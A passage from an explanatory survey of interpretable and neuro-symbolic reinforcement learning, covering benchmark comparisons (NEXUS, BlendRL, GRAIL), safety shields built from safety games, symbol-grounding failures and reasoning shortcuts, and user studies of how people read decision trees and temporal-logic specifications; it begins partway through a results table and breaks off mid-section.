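| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

All three versions of NEXUS did better than PPO and PQN in the standard games. When the enemies were removed from Seaquest, the symbolic version rescued more than three times as many divers, because its rules no longer selected the fighting skill when there was a diver to rescue. PPO and PQN did slightly worse without enemies, although the game should have been easier.

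The results were less favourable in Kangaroo, where removing the threats reduced the symbolic version's progress from 84% to 52%. The rules had not changed, so the problem probably lies in the neural skills, which had never trained on a level without threats, and reading the rules would not have revealed it.

BlendRL rescued more divers than NEXUS on average, though the results varied very widely, and both BlendRL and NUDGE climbed further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of the older systems' success in the simplified games to detailed hand-written logic, such as rules for when to fire and in which direction. NEXUS still needs some manual work, but less. GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the Atari games' manuals, and the researchers then set thresholds, reordered priorities and rebalanced rewards.

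The experiments also included Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. NEXUS learned all five selected skills, while PQN concentrated on some of them. When the player no longer needed to drink, every version of NEXUS did at least as well as before.

In another experiment, the researchers moved the symbolic rules from the policy to the reward. They trained a single PQN network and used the rules only to select which skill's reward it received at each step, much like a reward machine. This network did far worse than NEXUS in both Atari games. It learned some individual skills but did not coordinate them.

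NEXUS received the positions of objects directly from the game software. When the researchers added errors to this input, including a 10% chance of missing an object, all agents did significantly worse in Seaquest. If the errors were also present during training, NEXUS's performance fell only a little. In Kangaroo, performance unexpectedly rose when the errors appeared only at test time.

### Blocking one step ahead

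Rules that block actions let the network choose among the rest. The simplest kind is an *action mask*, a list of actions that are forbidden in the current state. The agent sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others. If the network gives the office robot's four moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the mask forbids the first, the rest become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The legality check in AutoHarness is similar, but it rejects a move after the model proposes it.

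A mask that checks only the next square can let the robot into a trap. Suppose there are three squares in a narrow corridor with a plant at the right end:

`wall | 1 | 2 | 3 | plant`

Square 3 is wet, so the robot may slide into the plant whichever move it tries there. The mask still allows the robot to move right from square 2 to square 3, because square 3 contains no plant, but the robot then has no safe move.

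### Shields

A shield avoids this by working out in advance which states can become traps. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by solving a *safety game* between the agent and its environment. In the corridor, the robot chooses a move, and the environment then chooses any possible result of that move. The robot wins if it never reaches an unsafe state, however the environment plays.

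Software solves the game by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Also mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible result that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in that region.

In the corridor, step 1 marks the plant. Step 2 marks square 3, because every move from there could end at the plant. Square 2 stays unmarked because the robot can safely move left, so the process stops.

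| Position | Move | Possible results | One-step mask | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | right | square 2 | allows | allows |
| Square 2 | left | square 1 | allows | allows |
| Square 2 | right | square 3 | allows | blocks |
| Square 3 | any | includes the plant | no safe move left | robot never gets here |

If square 2 were also wet and the robot could slide from it into square 3, the next round would mark square 2 as well. The shield would then stop the robot at square 1.

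#### The guarantee and its assumptions

In every state of the winning region, the agent has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to states in the region. An agent that starts there therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. This holds during and after training, whatever the network's weights. For the corridor, the shield guarantees G ¬`plant`, the formula for "never hit a plant".

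The method works for any *safety property*, meaning a requirement whose violation always shows within a finite number of steps. The property can depend on past events, as in "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", because an automaton can track the time. The shield cannot ensure that the robot delivers the coffee, since a robot that stays on square 1 forever is safe.

The guarantee also depends on a model of the environment. The model can be coarse and leave out everything that does not affect safety, such as whether the robot holds coffee, but it must include every result that can happen. If the model omitted the fact that square 3 is wet, the shield would let the robot enter it. The labelling function must also report the robot's position and the plants correctly, and the agent must start in the winning region. If that region is empty, no shield exists, and the designer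 has to relax the requirement.

#### Learning with a shield

A shield can give the network a list of allowed actions before it chooses, as a mask does, or replace an unsafe action with a safe one afterward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, warns that replacement can disrupt learning. If the network chooses to move right, but the shield moves the robot left and the robot earns a reward, the learning algorithm should credit the move left.

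Shields can also speed up learning, because the agent spends less time in parts of the environment where it would fail. Algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one, as long as the shield does not change, because the shielded environment is just another Markov decision process with fewer choices. The shield has to keep running after training, because a network that has always trained behind a shield may never have experienced a collision and so may not have learned to avoid one.

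According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the time needed to find the dangerous states grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The best methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A safety game treats a one-in-a-billion accident like a likely one. If any square in the office could be slippery, the winning region might be empty. A *probabilistic shield* instead allows an action if the risk stays below a chosen limit. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise x₀(s) is 0, and

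xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × xₕ₋₁(s′)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. The risk of a particular action is the same sum without the minimum.

Suppose on each move from the wet square, the robot slides into the plant with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves as intended. The safest plan after entering the square is to leave at once and never return, so entering has a risk of 0.2. A shield with a risk limit of 0.1 blocks the robot from entering, and one with a limit of 0.25 allows it.

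The shield calculates this risk as if the robot will act as safely as possible from then on. But the network may return to the wet square, and the shield will allow it each time. After ten visits, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. The review calls this the clear drawback of the approach. A stricter method counts the risks already taken, but it is harder to compute and can block an action because of an earlier risk that caused no harm.

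*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) points out that a strict shield may restrict exploration and lead to a worse policy, while accepting small risks early may reduce risk in the long run. In its tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents violated safety less often than unshielded ones and performed better.

### Shields without a complete model

Much of the work published in 2026 tries to reduce the need for an accurate model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) allows for transition probabilities known only to lie within certain sets. An engineer might know only that the chance of sliding is between 0.1 and 0.3. A shield that has to be safe for every value in this range must plan for 0.3. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe, and that it admits every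 policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the sets. The simple probabilistic shield does not guarantee that the policies it admits are safe, because individually acceptable risks can add up. They also combine their shield with methods that estimate the probabilities from samples. Guarantees from samples are probably approximately correct, so they have a small chance of failing.

*RECREG* (2026) assumes no prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. It trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible, and this policy takes over when the main policy's action is too risky. One version estimates the transition probabilities from experience and checks a limited number of steps ahead, which gives statistical guarantees. The other learns to estimate the risk directly, without a model, and guarantees that the estimates converge. Convergence is a weaker assurance for a real robot, because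 it does not rule out accidents while the estimates are still poor.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. One of its test environments is a slippery cliff with lava, much like the wet square beside the plant. Users do not have to write or inspect the model. This works because a simulator already contains the rules of its world, whereas in a real office someone would still have to find out which floors are slippery.

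## Whether a symbol means what its name says

A shield or a rule can keep the office robot away from plants only if `plant` is true whenever there is a plant. If the symbol's *grounding*, its link to the world, is wrong, a correct rule can produce the wrong behaviour.

Suppose the robot's labelling function is a neural network that looks for plants in camera images. In its training images, every plant was green and nothing else was, so the network has learned to detect the colour green. The rule `forbidden(M) :- leads_to(M, S), plant_at(S)` is still correct, but the robot now behaves like this:

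| On the next square | `plant_at(S)` | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Green fern | true | goes around it |
| Bare floor | false | drives on |
| Green doormat | true | makes a needless detour |
| Dried-out brown fern | false | drives into it |

The logic doesn't reveal the fault. If the owner asks why the robot hit the brown fern, the record shows that `plant_at(S)` was false and the rule therefore allowed the move, which is valid reasoning. A shield would also allow the move because it uses the same predicate. Taking more pictures would probably help if the detector's errors were random, but this detector will miss the fern every time.

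### Suggestive names

The name `plant` makes the fault easy to overlook. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for using *wishful mnemonics*. Ireson-Paine, summarising McDermott's paper, explains that these names describe what programmers would like their code to do, whether or not it does it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and misleads many people, "most prominently himself". Mitchell finds the same problem in AI benchmarks, which are named after the skills researchers hope to test.

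McDermott suggested replacing such names with meaningless ones to see whether the program still looks impressive. In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky applies this to a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" as `IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`. Replacing every name gives `G1071(G1072, G1073)`, and nobody can tell whether it is about happiness or hamburgers.

The office robot's rule would become `q1(M) :- q2(M, S), q3(S)`, and the robot would behave exactly as before. An engineer could still find out that `q3` means "something green" by putting different objects in front of the camera and recording when the symbol becomes true. The happiness program's symbols can't be tested this way because the program has no labelling function.

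Wishful names also appear in recent systems, such as RHO's `verify_grasp_lift`, which often approved an empty gripper.

### The argument from labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same observation. The post's example is a diagram of causes. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but Wentworth argues that the labels do most of the work:

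1. The mathematics ignores the labels. A program would treat the diagram the same way if "rain" and "sprinkler" were random strings. The same structure could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
2. Interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
3. For a node in a logical model, this means setting the label aside and working out what the node represents. That is the same task as working out what a neuron represents, and we are no better at it.

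It follows that logical models are no more interpretable than neural networks. Wentworth adds that neural networks may even be safer, because people don't assume they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

The renamed plant rule shows that the point about the mathematics is correct. The replies, most of them comments on the post, mainly challenge the rest of the argument.

Interpretation also includes knowing how the parts work together. One commenter points out that it would be a huge advance to discover that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic reasoning on a large set of variables, even if nobody knew what the variables meant. The commenter adds that anyone who builds the probabilistic model directly already knows this structure. Similarly, someone who reads the rule `q1(M) :- q2(M, S), q3(S)` without knowing what `q3` means still knows exactly how it affects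 the result.

A review of Wentworth's post compares a probabilistic model that has five unlabelled parts with a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem. The smaller model is easier to interpret. If an engineer needs 200 test images to check what one part responds to, checking five parts takes 1,000 images and checking 5,000 takes a million. The reviewer accepts the post's main point but considers its title too strong, and would have preferred one saying that logical systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

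Designers can choose what each symbol means and build the system to match. For instance, they can define a symbol by a map lookup or a distance threshold, and anyone can check that definition by reading it. One commenter notes that a neural network would also be interpretable if someone chose the meaning of every neuron and set the weights by hand. On this view, a system is hard to interpret because its parts are learned, whether they are neurons or logical symbols.

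The rejoinder is that no one could write or check enough labels for a model with the knowledge of a generally intelligent system. Such a model would have to cover everything from the colour of tyres to etiquette and tricks for solving maths problems, and the reviewer expects it to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, all learned from data. A researcher in probabilistic programming objects that some huge symbolic models, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software, are already useful and interpretable, although no single person understands all of either. But people wrote those programs, and it is still unclear whether software could learn something similar without losing the readable structure.

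The rejoinder is a prediction, and it matters little for an office robot with five predicates. In small systems, the argument from labels shows that someone has to test the labelling function, but the rules are still useful because an engineer can use them to identify the few symbols that need testing. The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to make very large systems interpretable by building them from logic. Language models can now write and name predicates, as GPT-4o did for BlendRL, but this doesn't solve the problem of checking the labels.

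### Reasoning shortcuts

The robot's plant detector learned from images in which someone had marked the plants. Such labels are expensive, so many systems that combine a neural network with rules train without them. The network outputs the predicates, fixed rules turn these into an answer, and the only training signal is whether the answer was right. A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when the answers are right and follow the rules, but the learned predicates have the wrong meanings.

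*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* uses the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network is trained on dashcam images labelled "stop" or "go". If it swaps the two concepts, so that `red_light` is true when there is a pedestrian and `pedestrian` is true when there is a red light, it still gives the correct answer for every training image, because the rule requires the car to stop in either case.

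The same network then goes into an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In the image | Ordinary rule, correct concepts | Ordinary rule, swapped | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | stop | go | **stop** |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
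| Both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at the pedestrian. More images of ordinary driving would not have prevented this, because the table already covers every combination of the two concepts. Even unlimited, error-free data cannot determine the right meanings if several combinations lead to the same answer and nothing else restricts what the network can learn.

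The number of shortcuts depends on how many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. If M combinations do, the network can map each of them to any of the M without changing the answer, which gives Mᴹ possible mappings. Three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings give the right answer every time. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light to go, there are three concepts and eight combinations, seven of which lead to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

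A network could learn these shortcuts, though it may still learn the right concepts. Researchers have found shortcuts in many standard tests, including one on driving. They do no harm if the only goal is to get the right answers under the original rule, but they matter when someone relies on what the symbols mean. If the concepts were swapped, the car's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light. Software could also prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would be about red lights.

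### What reduces shortcuts, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers, for example by marking which images contain pedestrians. This is expensive, because 20 true-or-false concepts have about a million combinations. Labelling only some of them may not be enough, since a flexible network can learn those correctly and still get the others wrong. Another AI model can supply the labels more cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. A less demanding method is to have people provide a few typical examples of each concept, then train the network to group new images around them. This works only if the network represents images of the same concept similarly enough for them to form a group.

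Training on several tasks can separate concepts that a network might confuse if it learned only one. If the car's network also learns from emergency drives, with the emergency rule and the correct actions, the swap no longer fits the data. Only three of the 26 shortcuts remain, and all of them confuse a pedestrian on their own with a pedestrian at a red light, which neither rule distinguishes. But someone has to collect the emergency drives, and it isn't always obvious which extra task would help.

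Designers can sometimes add a rule instead. A traffic light is never red and green at once, but a pedestrian can appear while the light is green. If the rules state that `red_light` and `green_light` cannot both be true, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights will break this rule in some images. Designers need no new labels for this, but someone must notice the ambiguity and know a fact that resolves it.

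The design of the network can also rule out shortcuts. Suppose the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both digits at once has 15 possible shortcuts. If one small network reads the digits one at a time, only one shortcut is left, in which it mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. In the driving example, one network could look only at traffic lights and another only at people. A person or another program would first have to mark where these are in each image, and mistakes in the marking would affect everything that follows.

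None of these methods is reliable everywhere. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, concept labels removed all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but none of the four methods tried on the driving test, including concept labels, removed them all.

Ordinary test scores cannot reveal a shortcut, because the final answers are still right. A method called *bears* looks for shortcuts without concept labels by training five to ten networks and encouraging them to differ. In the driving example, the networks would agree about green lights but disagree about which images contain red lights and which contain pedestrians. These disagreements show which concepts to distrust and which images are most worth labelling, but they do not correct the concepts.

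### GRAIL: learning what "left of" means

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of correct answers, and the reward can leave the meaning of a predicate just as open. BlendRL, the mixture of rules and a neural network from the previous section, avoided this problem by using fixed functions for its predicates, but these functions have to differ between games. In Kangaroo, being "left of a ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the useful comparison is between the player's position and the middle of the next gate.

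*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) replaces BlendRL's fixed functions with small neural networks that learn during training. Each network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and an object and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. Shindo and colleagues warn that with reward alone, nothing in the learning process prevents the agent from swapping "left" and "right".

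To discourage this, they have a language model, GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, write a general function for each predicate. During training, the system compares the learned truth value v with the language model's value q at 49 × 49 relative positions. The penalty at each position is

−q log v − (1 − q) log(1 − v)

Suppose q is 1 at a position that is clearly to the left. The penalty is 0.11 if the agent's value for `left_of` is 0.9, but 2.30 if the agent has swapped left and right and its value is 0.1. The penalty can fade to zero by the end of training, so that the agent can adapt the general meaning to the game.

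Training has two stages because the agent cannot learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean. In the first stage, there are no enemies, the rules are fixed, and the agent learns only the predicates. In the second, the predicates are fixed, and the agent learns to combine the rules with a neural policy in the full game.

The table shows average returns in the first stage. Ranges cover the versions with GPT-4o and Claude.

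| Source of the predicates' meanings | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Functions written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Functions written by a language model, unchanged | 910–1,112 | 559–783 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL | 3,540–3,625 | 874–981 |
| No predicates (neural network trained with PPO) | 1,045 | 453 |

GRAIL roughly matched the experts' functions in both games. The language model's guidance helped a lot in Kangaroo but not in Seaquest, where learning from reward alone worked about as well. In Skiing, training raised the score with Claude's functions from −5,388 to −5,021 but lowered the score with GPT-4o's from −5,171 to −5,253.

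The results in the full games were mixed. GRAIL with Claude had the highest return in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with its hand-written functions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, which was the goal. GRAIL with GPT-4o rescued all six 1.05 times per game.

The learned predicates did not keep their everyday meanings. In Skiing, `left_of_flag` came to mean "to the left of the flag and slightly uphill of it", because a skier has to steer before reaching the gate. In Kangaroo, the agent completed more goals as its predicates moved further from the language model's versions. A predicate can therefore become more useful for playing the game while matching its name less closely, and someone who reads only the rule will then misunderstand it.

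Some of the changes were mistakes. In some training runs, `left_of_ladder` was true for a ladder on a different floor, and `on_ladder` was biased towards the top floor, probably because reaching the top earned such a high reward. Shindo and colleagues found that this usually happened when they gave the language model's guidance too little weight.

They could see these errors by mapping where each predicate was true. This works because a predicate in GRAIL depends on only two numbers, so one picture shows every case in which it is true. GRAIL took the objects' positions directly from the game's memory, as in NEXUS, and was given the list of predicates and the rules in advance. A predicate that the office robot computes from a camera image depends on thousands of pixels, so no single picture can show every case in which it is true.

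## What people understand when they read rules

Someone who reads the office robot's six rules for its two-row corridor may want any of these:

- To predict one action. If the robot has coffee, is not above the office and has a plant on its right, it moves up.
- To grasp the whole policy. The robot fetches coffee, takes it to the office, and uses the upper row to get around plants.
- To judge whether the policy meets a goal, such as never hitting a plant.

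The last is much harder than it looks. Rule 5, which moves the robot up to get around a plant, can send it into a second plant in the upper row. Each rule seems sensible, and a reader will notice the problem only by thinking of a layout that the rules don't mention.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, names the first two aims. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Lipton suggests two versions, one based on the work needed for a single prediction and the other on the model's total size.

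A model's size and the work needed to follow one of its decisions can differ greatly. VIPER's tree for Pong had 769 nodes, but if it were balanced, no decision would take more than nine tests. A small neural network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and four outputs has only 64 weights and 12 other constants, so it is much shorter than the tree, but every decision takes 64 multiplications. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

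### Predicting one action

People can trace a small decision tree quickly. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a study in which 15 people worked out what each of three policies for cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, would do in five situations. The policies were a decision tree, an ordered list of rules, and a neural network with weights simplified to make the sums easier. Participants were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

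*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a smaller test with a driving policy. People saw the camera image and logic rules extracted from the network's neurons, then guessed which of two steering angles would follow. When they found the rules useful, they tended to guess correctly. The paper calls this a minimal experiment.

It is also possible to trace a tree without learning why it works. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The tree tests 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and these numbers have no known meaning. One path through it is:

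1. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is not above 1.97, so go left.
3. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is not above 20.08, so take action 7.

Anyone can follow these steps. But when the researchers asked a language model to explain the decision, it could only repeat that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. Lipton calls the missing property *decomposability*, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation.

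The study has other weaknesses. Participants answered only four questions and saw no other kind of policy for comparison. The questions were based on a tree cut down to three levels, while the game scores came from the full tree, so the results cannot show that the same policy was both readable and good at the game.

### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so researchers usually count things like rules and checks instead, as in the comparison of NEXUS with NUDGE. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify tree policies step by step, rerunning the policy to measure its return and several proxies for interpretability.

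Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tested such stand-ins on a large scale. They took trained neural networks for 16 tasks and distilled them into four kinds of simpler policy:

- linear policies, which use only weighted sums of the inputs
- decision trees
- *oblique* trees, whose tests can combine several inputs in a weighted sum
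- small neural networks.

This produced about 40,000 policies, counting different sizes and repeated training runs. Roughly 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

The researchers then *unfolded* the policies, which means translating them into plain Python that spells out every operation in order. Without this step, policies of the same kind received almost the same scores whatever their size, because software libraries hid the differences. One example is a linear policy for mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With descriptive names added, it is:

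```
left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575
coast = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed − 0.630
right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × speed + 0.054
```

The car takes the action with the highest score. When it is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and rolling left with a velocity of −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it accelerates to the left. If it is rolling right at 0.02 instead, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it accelerates to the right. The car pushes in whichever direction it is already moving, which builds up enough swing to escape. Anyone with a calculator can predict each action, but this strategy isn't written in any line of the program, so the reader has to work it out.

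Kohler and colleagues measured the time each program took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of predicting one, and the program's size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. Trees were easier than neural networks by time, but by size, networks could be easier than trees with a similar number of parameters, which is the difference that Lipton described.

#### What readability cost

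On some tasks, policies could be made more readable without performing worse. In the lunar lander task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing any return, and a small neural network offered the best compromise. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and only policies that were simple enough solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise.

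In Seaquest, however, none of the distilled policies reached the target score. Its state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong and 17 for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, where fairly readable policies succeeded. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy was. Seaquest may still have a readable solution, because the experiment covered only small policies distilled from existing networks. NEXUS did well at Seaquest with four rules, but it left the submarine's movements to neural skills.

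#### How far to trust the measures

Kohler and colleagues checked their measures of readability against the time software needs to prove properties of a policy. They generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in one range leads to an action in another, and timed the proofs that none does. The time fell exponentially as the networks became more readable by these measures. They tested only neural networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The test therefore doesn't show whether trees are easier to verify than networks, and a fast proof doesn't show that a person understands the policy.

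No one had to read any of the 40,000 policies. Kohler and colleagues point out that their results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. Renaming `plant_left` to `q3` would make a program smaller, so the program would count as slightly more readable. Loops are also a problem, because a person may understand a three-line loop at once, but unfolding it can produce hundreds of lines. The measures are most useful for comparing programs with the same inputs and no loops.

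### Judging whether a specification meets its goal

Researchers often describe temporal logic as readable without testing whether it is. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made such claims and found none whose authors had asked anyone else to interpret the formulas. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already criticized research on tree policies on similar grounds.

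Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting too close to the red players, who never moved. Participants had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win.

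The office robot shows why this is difficult. Suppose it should deliver coffee within 30 steps and stay away from plants, and the specification is

F₀₋₃₀(office distance < 0.2) ∧ G₀₋₃₀(plant distance > 0.5)

The formula allows the robot to drive straight to the office without any coffee, and one such run is enough to make the specification invalid. A reader may instead picture a run that also satisfies the formula, in which the robot fetches the coffee, avoids the plants and arrives on time.

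Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 specifications, and average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than random guessing, which would give 33%, but worse than always answering "valid", which would have scored about 50% because half of the specifications were valid.

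People were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants preferred specifications written in English but judged them no more accurately than formulas or decision trees. Those with experience in formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong.

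In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy with *active learning*, in which people practise a skill instead of only reading about it. Each of the 55 participants judged whether ten specifications for a simpler game were valid, so the chance level was 50%. Some participants had to support their answers by drawing routes on the map. A "valid" answer required three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and an "invalid" answer required one that satisfied it and lost. For one group, software also checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

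| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who gave up. All three groups did better than chance. Their accuracy did not differ statistically significantly, but drawing roughly doubled the time. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Confidence was again about the same for right and wrong answers. The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants had one fewer answer to choose from.

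One participant had the promising strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software show the reader routes that only just satisfy a specification.

Both experiments used abstract games, a single session and mostly beginners, so trained engineers working on a familiar system may do better. Neither asked people to judge a neural policy in the same way, which could well be harder. Even so, the results show that a person's approval, even a confident expert's, is weak evidence that a specification is right.

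### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Part of the difficulty is the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers who had learned linear temporal logic to translate short formulas into English, and English sentences into formulas. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
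| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

About half of the 57 students misread "until", treating "a until b" as if b never had to happen. The formula ¬`plant` U `office` requires the robot to reach the office eventually, but these students would accept a robot that avoids plants and never reaches the office.

In writing, the most common mistake was to leave out "always". Suppose the robot must never visit its charger while it is holding coffee. With → for "if … then", the correct formula is

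G(`has_coffee` → ¬`charger`)

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. The robot has no coffee at that point, so every run satisfies the formula, including one in which the robot later takes the coffee to the charger. A reward or shield built from this formula would have no effect.

Operator names can also mislead people. One of the tools used `after` for the "next" operator, which some students misunderstood because of the word's everyday meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed it `next_state`, and their data suggest that the new name helped.

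### How reading a tree exposed a fault in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that reading a policy can be useful. Its agents receive a list of objects with properties such as position. Fixed functions compute relations from these properties, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER turns this network into a decision tree.

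In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The researchers followed the tree's decisions and found that it positioned its paddle mainly by the height of the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball's position. They found that this worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

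To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. The tree's score dropped to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary neural agents trained on the screen image. Reading the tree had led the researchers to a fault that the neural agents shared. They would probably not have found it with *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, because the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which are what a sensible player would attend to.

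Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible paddle.

This worked because the tree's inputs had meaningful names. An input called "vertical distance between the paddles" immediately looks suspicious, but nobody would have suspected one called "feature 13". Well-chosen relations also improved the trees' performance in six of nine games. However, the positions came directly from the game's memory, so the researchers did not have to question whether the inputs were correct.

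The researchers who built the agents found this fault themselves, and the same was true of SYMPOL's wall-following tree. A stronger test would give outsiders a policy with a planted fault and compare how often they find it when they read the rules and when they only watch recordings of the agent.

The Pong researchers also had an easier task than Siu and colleagues' participants in the temporal-logic experiments. The researchers only had to notice one odd dependency, not understand the whole tree or consider every possible game, and they could check their suspicion by running the game. The participants had to rule out every losing plan in their heads. Someone who finds a fault by reading a policy learns much more than someone who reads it and finds none.

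## What can be proved about a rule-based policy

Verification means proving that a policy has a property for every input that a model covers, so it can rule out faults that a reader might overlook. What the model must include depends on the property. "Never move right when there is a plant on the right" is about a single decision, so the rules alone are enough to check it. "Never hit a plant" is about whole runs, so proving it also requires a model of where each move takes the robot.

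### Checking a single decision

The office robot takes the action of the first rule whose conditions hold. Suppose a programmer has put two of its six rules in the wrong order, so that the list begins:

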